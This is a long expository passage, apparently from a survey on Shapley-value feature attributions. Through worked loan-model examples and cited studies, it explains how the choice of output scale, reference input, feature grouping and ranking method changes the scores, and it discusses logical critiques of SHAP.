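A residual shows that a feature interacts with at least one other feature, but not how strongly it interacts with each. Interaction indices score groups of features as well as single ones. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes one family, the n-Shapley values, which add interactions among up to n features and still account for the whole output. They build on an index that Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999. With n = 2, the three models with identical bars have different scores.

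| Model | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Additive model | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Third model | 1 | 4.25 | 6.25 | −6 |

These are the coefficients of the three formulas, because no interaction in the models involves more than two features. With larger interactions, the analyst must choose an index. Kumar and colleagues compare their residuals with the Shapley–Taylor index. For groups smaller than a chosen maximum group size, this index uses only the worths of the group and its subsets. Suppose a model adds 1 only when three features are all present. If the maximum is three, the index gives every pair a score of 0 and the triple a score of 1. The residual of each feature is nonzero, so the analyst can tell that there is an interaction but not which features take part.

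Including more interactions gives a more complete picture but makes the list longer. With twenty features, an analyst reports 20 numbers without interactions, 210 with pairs, and 1,048,575 with every possible group, which is as many as it takes to write down the game itself.

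## Choices that change the game: output scale, reference input and grouping

An analyst who explains a model chooses whether to explain a probability or its log-odds, which reference input to compare with, and which features to treat as separate players. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit only multiplies every temperature by the same factor and adds a constant, but changing one of these choices can alter the worths of coalitions in other ways. When it does, it creates a new game, whose scores usually can't be worked out from the old scores alone.

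Researchers often justify Shapley scores by pointing out that only one rule satisfies Shapley's axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi listed nine lines of research that had nevertheless ended up with different methods, and concluded that this variety was "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That conclusion is a little harsh, because Shapley's theorem does fix the scores once the game is chosen. The "many Shapley values" of their title come from different games.

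### Log-odds and probability

A bank may prefer to explain the probability of repayment, which is an increasing function of the log-odds.

| Coalition | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| A | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 |
| C | 2 | 0.881 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.731 |
| A, C | 3 | 0.953 |
| B, C | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| A, B, C | 5.5 | 0.996 |

With the probabilities as worths, the Shapley values are 0.130 for A, 0.032 for B and 0.334 for C. They add up to 0.496, the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.996. A's score is now about four times B's, whereas on the log-odds scale B's was higher, at 1.25 to A's 1. C's score is about ten times B's, up from 2.6 times on the log-odds scale.

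The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A's one unit adds 23 percentage points when it takes the log-odds from 0 to 1, but only 0.7 points when it takes them from 4.5 to 5.5. B contributes only after C has joined, when the log-odds are already 2 or 3, past the steep part of the curve. Its 2.5 units then add 10.8 or 4.3 points, respectively.

With only two features and a single reference input, this reversal is impossible. The Shapley formula then gives φ₁ − φ₂ = v({1}) − v({2}), so the feature with the higher worth alone has the higher score, and an increasing function can't change which worth is higher. With three features, the difference between A and B is an average of two comparisons, one without C and one with it:

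$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\tfrac12\bigl(v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(v(\{A,C\})-v(\{B,C\})\bigr).$$

In log-odds, A is ahead of B by 1 in the first comparison and behind by 1.5 in the second, so B leads overall. In probabilities, A is ahead by 0.231 in the first and behind by 0.036 in the second, so A leads overall. Converting log-odds to probabilities keeps the same one ahead in each comparison but changes the margins, and the overall ranking depends on the average of those margins.

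The order of two features can change between log-odds and probability when the worths are averages over reference rows, because the average probability is not an increasing function of the average log-odds. This explains why an example in the documentation of SHAP, the most widely used software for these scores, seems to contradict the rule about two features. In *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, a made-up model adds 1 to the log-odds if one feature is positive and 100 if another exceeds 1.5. Two other features have no effect. For an input where both active features are zero, their scores are −0.506 and −6.0 in log-odds but −0.113 and −0.027 in probability, so their order reverses. The worths are averages over 500 reference rows, and the second feature exceeds 1.5 in about 6 per cent of them. If we know only the first feature, the average log-odds are 6, because of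 those rows, but the average probability is just 0.53. If we know only the second, the average log-odds are 0.51 and the average probability is 0.62.

Two models can also have the same log-odds scores but different probability scores. The additive model A + 1.25B + 3.25C has the same log-odds scores as the loan model but different coalition worths, so the logistic curve affects it differently.

| Model | Log-odds scores (A, B, C) | Probability scores (A, B, C) |
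|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 1, 1.25, 3.25 | 0.130, 0.032, 0.334 |
| Additive model | 1, 1.25, 3.25 | 0.104, 0.129, 0.262 |

Therefore, no formula can convert one kind of score into the other. Multiplying the loan model's log-odds scores by 0.496/5.5 gives 0.090, 0.113 and 0.293. These numbers add up to the right total, but they still rank B above A and are not the Shapley values of the probability game. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescales log-odds scores to describe probabilities, and finds that plots summarizing many inputs order the important features differently on the two scales.

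A feature's probability score also depends on the other features, even when the model has no interactions in log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives this for models that add up their features before converting the sum to a probability. If a model computes A + 2C, A scores 1 in log-odds for every applicant who has it. In probability, A scores 0.231 for an applicant who has only A and 0.151 for one who has both features.

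The choice of scale depends on what the user cares about. SHAP's documentation describes log-odds as units of evidence, which suit adding and subtracting. On the probability scale, strong evidence that moves a prediction from 98 to 99.99 per cent counts for less than weaker evidence that moves one from 50 to 60 per cent. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example where probability obscures the effect of losing evidence. A triage note contains two redundant warning signs, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore scores its models, which decide in a single pass and are usually very confident, in log-odds. A lender calculating expected losses multiplies by probabilities, so it has good reason to explain those instead.

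Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of output scale matters in a language model. The model answered 120 questions, and for each token (word or word fragment) of an answer, Nguyen scored the prompt's tokens separately for the answer token's logit, log-probability and probability. The rank correlation between the scores (1 means identical orders) was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, a relative of the Shapley value that adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. On this model the sum of the scores often fell far short of the correct total or overshot it, so numerical error may explain some of the disagreement.

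### The reference input

The loan scores so far compare the applicant with someone who has none of the three features. Suppose the bank instead uses a reference applicant with a clean repayment record (feature C). The empty coalition is now worth 2, and C adds nothing to any coalition because the reference already has it. B adds 2.5 whenever it joins. The scores are 1 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, which add up to 3.5.

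C has gone from the highest score to the lowest, although the model and the applicant are the same. Its score is 0 because this applicant's repayment record is the same as the reference's, so the 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores repayment records. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that this is easy to overlook with categorical features, where an input and a reference often share a value, and that a shared value can also hide interactions.

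Most software uses many reference inputs and averages the results. By linearity, each score is the average of the scores against the individual references. If half the reference applicants have nothing and the other half have only a clean record, A scores 1, B 1.875 and C 1.625. B scores higher than C whenever more than 4/9 of the reference applicants have a clean record.

American lenders must choose a comparison group when they tell rejected applicants the reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that the official interpretations of Regulation B, which requires these reasons, allow comparisons with all applicants or with those at or slightly above the passing score. In their simulated credit data, one rejected applicant has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. Compared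 with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, delinquency makes the largest contribution. Compared with narrowly passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27 per cent of their credit on average, revolving credit use makes the largest contribution. The main reason the applicant receives, and perhaps acts on, therefore depends on a sampling rule that neither the model nor the Shapley formula determines.

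### Filling in absent features

When the reference is a whole data set, the analyst also has to decide which rows may supply the values of absent features. The marginal method draws them from all rows, while the conditional method draws them only from rows that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two methods give the same worths only when the features are independent.

Suppose the bank's data contain a fourth feature D, pension contributions, which the model ignores. Half the applicants have a steady job (A), and exactly those applicants pay into a pension. Neither feature is related to B or C. A steady job adds 1 to the log-odds, so this part of the model contributes 0.5 on average and 1 for our applicant. The marginal method draws A's value from all applicants even when D is known, so A scores 0.5 and D scores 0. With the conditional method, knowing that the applicant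 pays into a pension reveals the steady job, so knowing either A or D raises the expected output by 0.5. Whichever joins second adds nothing, so A and D score 0.25 each.

D is not a null player in the conditional game, so its score does not violate the null player axiom. The axiom concerns the worths of coalitions, but users usually care about whether the model uses a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a linear model trained on data about 442 diabetes patients. The model uses only three of ten features, yet the conditional method gives nonzero scores to the other seven. When they instead took the values of absent features from a single reference input, all seven scored zero.

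They also found that the conditional method can break down on continuous data. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data set, any one feature identifies the patient. The first feature to join then accounts for the whole difference from the average, and the rest add nothing, so all ten features score the same. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. Analysts can avoid it by also counting rows with similar values, but then they have to choose how similar the values must be.

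The marginal method has a different weakness in that it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as a pension without a job. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness, using a classifier that can be unfair on real data but looks fair on other inputs. The marginal method is better for showing what a model uses, since a feature the model ignores always scores zero. The conditional method is better for showing which facts about a person predict the model's output, including facts that stand in for others. An auditor looking for a substitute for race might want both methods.

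Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, arrange the common definitions of worth from local to global.

| Worth of a coalition | What the scores divide |
|---|---|
| Output with absent features copied from one reference input | The difference from that input's output |
| Average of such outputs over many reference inputs | The difference from the average output |
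| Average output among inputs that share the coalition's values | The same difference, with credit for what each feature reveals |
| Variance of the output that the coalition's features explain | The variation over the whole data set |

Scores in the last row are in squared units and don't describe any individual. In an insurance example from Borgonovo and colleagues, the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the whole portfolio.

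### Splitting and merging features

The bank may store the clean repayment record in two columns, such as no missed credit card payments and no missed loan payments. Suppose the model computes

log-odds = A + C1 + C2 + 2.5·B·C1·C2,

and that the two columns always have the same value in the bank's data. Every applicant gets the same output as before. But the interaction of 2.5 now has three members instead of two, so each gets a third of it. B's score falls from 1.25 to 0.83, which puts it below A. C1 and C2 score 1.83 each, or 3.67 together, compared with 3.25 for the single C. If there were nine columns that all had to be present, B would score 0.25.

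Splitting C changes the scores because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the players involved, and the analyst decides what counts as a player. Without interactions, the parts of C would add up to its old score. Merging features also changes the game. If the bank treats B and C as one player, "credit history", that player scores 4.5 and A scores 1.

Data preparation often splits features without anyone intending to change the explanation. One-hot encoding, for example, replaces a category such as occupation with one yes-or-no column per occupation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that if each column is a player, the software may create people with several occupations. The paper recommends treating the original features as players and applying the encoding inside the model. Hwang and colleagues mention that an explanation may credit a low cancer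 risk both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false.

Sudjianto and Burakov merge features for a similar reason. A person's credit utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. They also warn that adding up the software's scores for the single fields in a group generally doesn't give the group's Shapley value. For the split repayment record, for example, the two figures differ (3.67 and 3.25).

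In language models, an analyst also has to decide whether to treat the words that the model has already written as players. In Nguyen's experiment, these words received 29 per cent of the total absolute score, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent, and markers that structure the conversation 36 per cent. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first explains the next word given everything so far, while the second explains what the prompt contributed to it.

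### Experiments with the encoding of age and race

Hwang and colleagues tested how much such routine decisions matter, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They grouped ages into buckets and retrained the model each time. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people, and it often dropped three to five places where it had been the most important feature. A 20-place move was possible with only eight features because one-hot encoding had split them into more columns.

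They also changed the buckets without retraining the model. For one person, replacing exact ages with 12 equally wide buckets reduced age's score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth. An algorithm that searched for bucket boundaries to make age look unimportant usually succeeded more than equal widths did, and at least 88 per cent of the explanations still added up to the original decision. On a second task, predicting public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced race's score to nearly zero. A company could use this to hide discrimination from an auditor who sees only the prepared data.

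Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found smaller effects on rankings. Patel trained a model on another census data set, froze it, and replaced each age in the model's input with the midpoint of its bucket. With three equally wide buckets, every age under 41 became 29. For 120 people, the typical change in age's score was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from rerunning the software with different random samples. But the median rank correlation between old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same.

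Patel's worst buckets changed the predicted class for 5.8 per cent of people and barely changed the model's accuracy. Yet between 45 and 94 per cent of people, depending on the buckets, had a large change in age's score while their predicted class stayed the same, so a company that checked only its predictions would miss the change.

The 20 places in Hwang and colleagues' study are an extreme case after retraining, while Patel reports medians for a frozen model. Patel also scored the 12 original features instead of the 106 columns that the model received. Patel proves that bucketing the inputs to a frozen model gives exactly the same Shapley scores as explaining the original model with a changed input and a changed reference. The experiment therefore changes the worths of the coalitions, and so the game, although the model stays the same.

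### Comparing inputs, classes and models

Two scores measure the same kind of contribution if they have the same output unit, the same reference and the same players. The first loan applicant scores 3.25 for a clean record (C), and the second, whose file lacks a long credit history, scores 2. These scores meet all three conditions, so a clean record adds more to the model's output for the first applicant than for the second.

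The consequences depend on which of the three conditions fails. If only the references differ, Ann can still rank the two roles, but the comparison is no longer about the applicants alone. If one score is in log-odds and the other in probability, she can't compare them until she decides how much a unit of each matters to her.

The reference may differ between people when the software chooses it separately for each one. Sudjianto and Burakov's second reference group consists of passing applicants who resemble the rejected one, so two rejected applicants may have different groups. Each gets a relevant explanation, but if one has a higher score for delinquency, the difference may be due only to their reference groups.

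To compare classes, Chen and Guo explain either the probability of each class or the difference between two classes' probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so a feature's scores for all the classes add up to 0 and can't all be positive. In the loan model, A scores 0.130 for "repays" and −0.130 for "defaults". A feature can score positively for every class on logits, where adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

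Comparisons between models need even more care. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies Shapley scores to a logistic regression and a neural network, and compares only rankings within each model because it treats their outputs as being on different scales. Both outputs are formally log-odds, but one unit may not mean the same thing in both models. If a second bank's model computes twice the log-odds of ours, it ranks applicants in the same order but doubles every Shapley score, and at least one of the two models is miscalibrated.

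Analysts can reduce this problem by recalibrating both models so that their probabilities match how often people repay. Recalibrating only by rescaling and shifting the log-odds doesn't change the order of the features, but Sudjianto and Burakov note that it can change which applicants count as narrowly passing, and therefore the reference. The two models must also divide the attribution among the same features or groups of features. A bank that stores repayment records in two columns will give B a lower score than a bank that stores them in one, even if their models make identical predictions.

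### Percentage shares

Analysts sometimes avoid the question of units by reporting each score as a percentage of the total. This removes a common factor, so the second bank's doubled scores give the same shares as ours. But each share also depends on the other scores. C's score falls from 3.25 for the first loan applicant to 2 for the second, yet its share of the total rises from 59 to 67 per cent because B's contribution disappears.

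Shares are worse when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If two features score 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 3,000 per cent and −2,900 per cent. If the second score were −3.1, the total would be −0.1 and the shares would be −3,000 per cent and 3,100 per cent. A change of 0.2 in one score reverses the sign of both shares, so the feature that pushes the output up gets a negative share. If the total is exactly zero, the shares are undefined.

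Dividing scores by a negative total reverses the order of the features, even when the total isn't close to zero. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with rules that divide the total in proportion to what each feature adds alone. In their example, one feature is worth −3 alone, another is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 1. The proportional rule gives 3 to the first feature and −2 to the second, whereas their Shapley values are −2 and 3. Hiraki and colleagues explain that such mixtures of signs are unusual in traditional cooperative games but arise naturally when the players are features.

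Patel instead divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores. The features with scores of 3 and −2.9 then get 51 per cent and −49 per cent, and a small change in either score barely changes these percentages. However, they are shares of the total absolute score. They no longer divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference, and a reader can't tell from them whether that difference was large or small.

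### Publishing the choices with the scores

Since scores don't reveal the game they came from, analysts have to report it. *We need to explain our explanations* (Pliatsika, 2026) proposes that every explanation come with a Shapley Value Explainability Card. For the first set of loan scores, the card might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Intended context | Which facts support this applicant's prediction? |
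| Input explained | An applicant with A, B and C |
| Model | A + 2C + 2.5·B·C |
| Output | Log-odds of repayment |
| Reference | An applicant with none of the three |
| Players | A, B and C, each separately |
| Filling in | Absent features take the reference's values |
| Other | Exact calculation, no sampling |

In one of Pliatsika's case studies, two cards can lead to different conclusions about discrimination. A model trained on synthetic data answers "no", "maybe" or "yes" to people applying for an audition, based on their muscle mass, height and gender. In the middle range of muscle mass, men always get "maybe", while women get it only if they are taller than 50 on the height scale. A woman in this range with a height of 47 gets "no". When she is compared with all applicants, muscle mass has the highest score, and gender's score is also high. Pliatsika then compared her only with people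 who got "maybe", and explained whether the model answers "maybe" instead of its answer in general. Muscle mass now contributes nothing, and gender is the main reason. The second explanation fits her agent's question of why she wasn't put on the waiting list.

Pliatsika considers the objection that a single standard method would be better because many options could overwhelm readers and make models hard to compare. Pliatsika replies that a standard method also imposes a standard question, which may not be the one the reader asked. This reply is convincing for the woman at the audition, but the objection has some force when people compare scores. A bank comparing applicants needs to make the same choices for all of them, and can then add a second explanation for an individual who asks a different question.

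Others argue that the disagreement between methods would disappear if researchers knew the true causes behind the data. Pliatsika agrees that causal knowledge would help fill in absent features, but it would not settle whom to compare the applicant with, or whether to explain a probability or a decision.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar checklist of ten items that also covers other attribution methods. Neither list guarantees that others can reproduce the scores. In another of Pliatsika's case studies, the software explained how a network recognizes handwritten digits, using 100 randomly chosen images as the reference. With a second random set of 100 images from the same collection, the software highlighted noticeably different pixels. The cards for the two explanations would be identical unless they identified the actual images.

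## What a ranking of input features says

Once an analyst has fixed the output, the reference input and the players, a Shapley bar chart puts the features in a definite order. In the utility reading, one feature ranks above another if Ann would prefer the first feature's role to the second's. The easiest way to see what the order means for the model is to subtract one score from the other, because most of the Shapley formula cancels.

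### The comparison behind every ranking

Let S be a coalition of s players that contains neither i nor j. The Shapley formula weights i's marginal contribution to S by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, and i's marginal contribution to S with j by (s + 1)!(n − s − 2)!/n!. It weights j's contributions to S and to S with i in the same way. When we subtract j's score from i's, the worth of S cancels, and so does the worth of S with both players. What remains is the worth of S with i minus the worth of S with j, multiplied by the sum of the two weights. That sum is s!(n − s − 2)!/n! times (n − s − 1) + (s + 1), which is n, so

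$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr).$$

The weights add up to 1, and each size of S from 0 to n − 2 has the same total weight, 1/(n − 1). So i ranks above j if the output is higher with i but not j than with j but not i, on average over the other features that might be known. In the story about the bank's data suppliers, Ann can afford only one of two facts and has no idea how reliable the other connections are, so she should buy the fact with the higher score.

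With three features, each pair is compared twice, once with the third feature absent and once with it present. C's worth is 2 and B's is 0 when A is absent, and C's is 3 and B's is 1 when A is present, so C would rank higher however we weighted the two comparisons. B ranks above A but is ahead in only one of their two comparisons, so their order depends on the weights. The bar chart doesn't show which rankings depend on the weights, and with twenty features each pair involves 262,144 comparisons.

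Every coalition in the formula contains exactly one of the two players, so the worth of all the features together, which is the model's output for the applicant, never appears and has no effect on the order. Suppose the bank suspects that perfect files are forged and subtracts 6 from the log-odds of anyone who has all three features. Our applicant's log-odds fall from 5.5 to −0.5. The three features share this interaction equally, so each score falls by 2, to −1 for A, −0.75 for B and 1.25 for C. The order is still C, B, A, although the combination alone now makes the applicant look like a bad risk.

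In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give an extreme example in which a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. The expected output is zero if even one feature is unknown, so a feature changes it only when it is the last to become known, and all the features tie. With values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/3. Kumar and colleagues object that a feature's score ignores how large its value is. The tie is defensible, since replacing any of the three values with its average would reduce the output to zero, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which value is unusual.

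### Keeping one feature or removing one

Two of the comparisons correspond to simple experiments. When S is empty, we compare the output when only i is known to the output when only j is known. This ranks features by what each adds alone. When S contains all the other features, we compare the output without j to the output without i. This ranks features by how much the output falls when we remove each one.

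For the loan applicant, the gains from keeping only A, B or C are 1, 0 and 2, and the losses from removing only A, B or C are 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

An applicant with an empty file who can supply one document should look at the gains, where A ranks above B. An applicant with a full file who is about to lose a document should look at the losses, where B ranks above A. The Shapley order matches the losses here only because the interaction is large. If it were 1.5 instead of 2.5, B's Shapley score would be 0.75, below A's, although removing B would still lower the model's output more than removing A.

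With three features, the Shapley ranking gives each of the two experiments a weight of one half. With twenty features, each has a weight of 1/19, so nearly 90 per cent of the ranking comes from situations in which the reader knows some but not all of the other features, which is never true of someone with a complete file.

### Questions that people bring to a ranking

Kumar and colleagues start from a legal argument by Selbst and Barocas that people want explanations in order to be treated with dignity by companies, to learn how to get a different result, and to debate whether a model's rules are justified.

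Even the sign of a score can mislead someone who wants a different result. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one input, x, and output 2 − (x − 1)². In the population, x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so their only feature scores +2. They might conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is the model's highest possible output. The score compares them with the average person, but they need a comparison with values they could reach. A better reference input would not fully solve this, because the Shapley value averages several marginal contributions, and the effect of changing one feature while leaving the rest alone is only one of them.

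People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. To explain why a beetle has long wings, people would rather cite the temperature, which every long-winged beetle needs, than the mutation, since the other mutation would have had the same effect. If the players are the temperature and the beetle's one mutation, neither has any effect alone, so each scores 1/2 and they tie in the ranking.

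Developers may want to know whether a mistake in processing the data affected a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, or whether it would be more accurate without a feature. Kumar and colleagues doubt that developers can answer any of these questions directly from Shapley values, though the values may help them decide where to look.

### Choosing features for a model

Data scientists also use Shapley rankings to decide which features to keep. The worth of a coalition of features is then a measure of performance, such as the accuracy of a model trained on only those features. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen argued in 2021 that Shapley's axioms can work against feature selection.

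Suppose a bank has credit scores from two agencies that nearly always agree. Either score raises accuracy by 6 points, and adding the other then gains nothing. Income adds 2.5 points whenever it is included. Each credit score has a Shapley value of 3, and income has 2.5. If the bank keeps the two top-ranked features, it gains 6 points, but it would gain 8.5 by keeping one credit score and income. If income added 3.5 points, it would rank first, yet a bank that could keep only one feature should choose a credit score. These problems arise because the symmetry and efficiency axioms make the two credit scores split the 6 points.

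The bank could merge the copies into one player if it noticed them. It could also add features one at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, which would find the best pair here. This method fails when features help only together. If two features add 6 points jointly and nothing alone, and a third always adds 1, the method picks the third first, while the Shapley value correctly ranks both features in the pair above it.

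Copies also affect explanations of single predictions. Kumar and colleagues point out that with the conditional method, two fairness audits of the same model can disagree if a feature perfectly tracks a protected characteristic and only one audit counts that feature as a separate player.

### Ranking by absolute size

Bar charts usually sort features by absolute size so that strong evidence against an outcome also appears near the top. This keeps the order of two positive scores and reverses the order of two negative ones. If i's score is positive and j's is negative, i comes first when the sum of the two scores is positive. The worth of all the features together cancels from a difference between scores but not from a sum, so it affects the order when the signs differ. In the suspicious bank example, the scores of A, B and C are −1, −0.75 and 1.25. Subtracting 6 for a perfect file left the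 signed order at C, B, A, but the order by absolute size is C, A, B.

Absolute scores still satisfy two of the axioms, since a null player gets zero and players who contribute equally get equal scores. They violate efficiency because the applicant's absolute scores add up to 3, while the applicant's log-odds differ from the reference's by −0.5. They also violate linearity. A game and the same game with its signs reversed have the same absolute scores, but the two games add up to the null game, in which every player scores zero.

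In the utility reading, the absolute score is not neutral to ordinary risk because it is not linear. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann gets a role worth 2 or the same role in the reversed game, worth −2. The average of the two games is the null game, so if Ann is risk-neutral, she is indifferent between the coin toss and a null role. If her utility were the absolute score, she would value the coin toss at 2 and the null role at 0, and would rather lose 2 than gain 1. Nobody wants to maximize this when the units are money. The absolute score is better understood as a distance from the null role, which makes it suitable for finding the features that moved the output most in either direction.

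### Averaging over a data set

To rank features for a whole model, analysts often average each feature's absolute scores over many people, because positive and negative scores tend to cancel. Kumar and colleagues show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so its signed scores average to zero. A lottery that gives Ann a feature's role in a randomly drawn applicant's game is worth the mean signed score to her, so ranking features by mean absolute score does not rank these lotteries by their value to her.

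Ranking features by mean absolute score also involves a choice about how to count rare effects. Suppose a bankruptcy lowers the log-odds by 10 and appears in 1 per cent of files, while owning a home raises them by 1 and half the applicants own a home.

| Feature | Scores | Mean absolute score | Mean squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | −9.9 for 1%, 0.1 for 99% | 0.198 | 0.99 |
| Owning a home | 0.5 for 50%, −0.5 for 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

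Owning a home ranks first by the mean absolute score, at about 2.5 times the score for bankruptcy. By the mean squared score, which here is the variance that each feature contributes to the output, bankruptcy ranks first by a factor of four. The mean absolute score is still zero for null features and equal for interchangeable ones, but the means don't add up to any quantity that the model computes. Averaging two models also doesn't average their mean absolute scores. If two models use a feature in exactly opposite ways, the feature has a positive mean absolute score in each, but a score of zero in the averaged model, which ignores it.

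### Features that a prediction does not need

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a more radical criticism, based on a logical definition of explanations. It calls a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

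One of their classifiers has four features with values 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four ones, the output is 0. Fixing the first three features guarantees this output, and any set of features that guarantees it must include all three, so the fourth feature is irrelevant. But when the worth of a coalition is the average output over all inputs that match this one on the coalition's features, the first three features score −0.12 each and the fourth scores 0.17, which is both the highest score and the largest in absolute value.

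The 0.17 reflects the fourth feature's effect on the average output. Only 3 of the 16 possible inputs give an output of 1, and all of them have a 1 in the fourth position, so learning that the fourth feature is 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 6/16. The fourth feature isn't a null player, so its score violates no axiom. Its value is evidence for an output of 1, but the other three features override that evidence.

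A relevant feature can also score zero. In another example, the third feature determines whether the classifier outputs the value of the first or the second. When all three features are 1, the third is relevant because fixing it and the second guarantees an output of 1. Its contribution is −0.25 when only the first feature is known, 0.25 when only the second is known, and 0 otherwise. These contributions cancel, so its score is 0.

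Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of features from four up, there are classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. They also give lower bounds on how many functions have the various defects. For irrelevant features with nonzero scores, the bound is about 250 of the 65,536 functions with four features, and it shrinks rapidly as a share of all functions as features are added. The bounds are loose, so the true shares could be much larger, but the proofs don't show that analysts often meet such cases.

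Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a smaller example with numerical outputs.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input in the last row, the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, yet it scores 0 and the second feature scores 0.25. With only two features, the difference between their scores equals the difference between the average outputs when each feature alone is known. The average output is 1 when the first feature is 1 and 1.25 when the second is 1, so the second ranks higher. This ranking is right if we want to know which fact would lead us to expect a higher output, but wrong if we want to know which feature determines the output.

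The problem remains with a fixed reference input. When Létoffé and colleagues change the first two outputs to 0 and 2 and use the first row as the reference, the scores become 0 and 1. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a continuous function of two numbers with the same flaw, so the problem isn't limited to functions whose outputs jump between a few values.

### Redefining the worth of a coalition

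Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the game, so that a coalition is worth 1 if its features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. For numerical outputs, the analyst first decides how close two outputs must be to count as the same. The features then resemble the parties in Serrano's parliament. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw this parallel with the index of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, which measures a member's chance of turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

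In the table above, the redefined scores are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. In the classifier with four features, they are 1/3 for each of the first three and 0 for the fourth. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's redefined score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Changing the classifier's outputs on other inputs does not change the scores, provided that the same inputs still match the prediction.

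These scores fit a different question. In the loan model, suppose the bank approves our applicant if the log-odds reach a threshold, and we want to explain the approval.

| Threshold | Smallest sufficient sets | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A and C; B and C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 4 | B and C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | A, B and C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The difference formula still applies, but i now ranks above j if i completes sufficient sets more often than j does. A and B tie at three of the four thresholds. The scores add up to 1, are never negative and don't depend on whether the applicant passed narrowly or easily. They help someone who wants to know what secured the decision, but not a lender who wants to know how much each fact reduced the risk.

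For some classes of logical circuit, ordinary scores can be computed in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the redefined scores exactly is NP-hard. They therefore also try a faster version, which runs the standard software on a model that outputs 1 if the prediction matches the applicant's and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees, they counted the inputs for which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. This happened on 43 of 112 inputs with the standard scores and on none with the faster version. The trees came from earlier work on such failures, so the 43 doesn't indicate how often they happen elsewhere. The faster version also turns every model into a yes-or-no classifier, and Huang and Marques-Silva's examples show that such classifiers can have the same problem.

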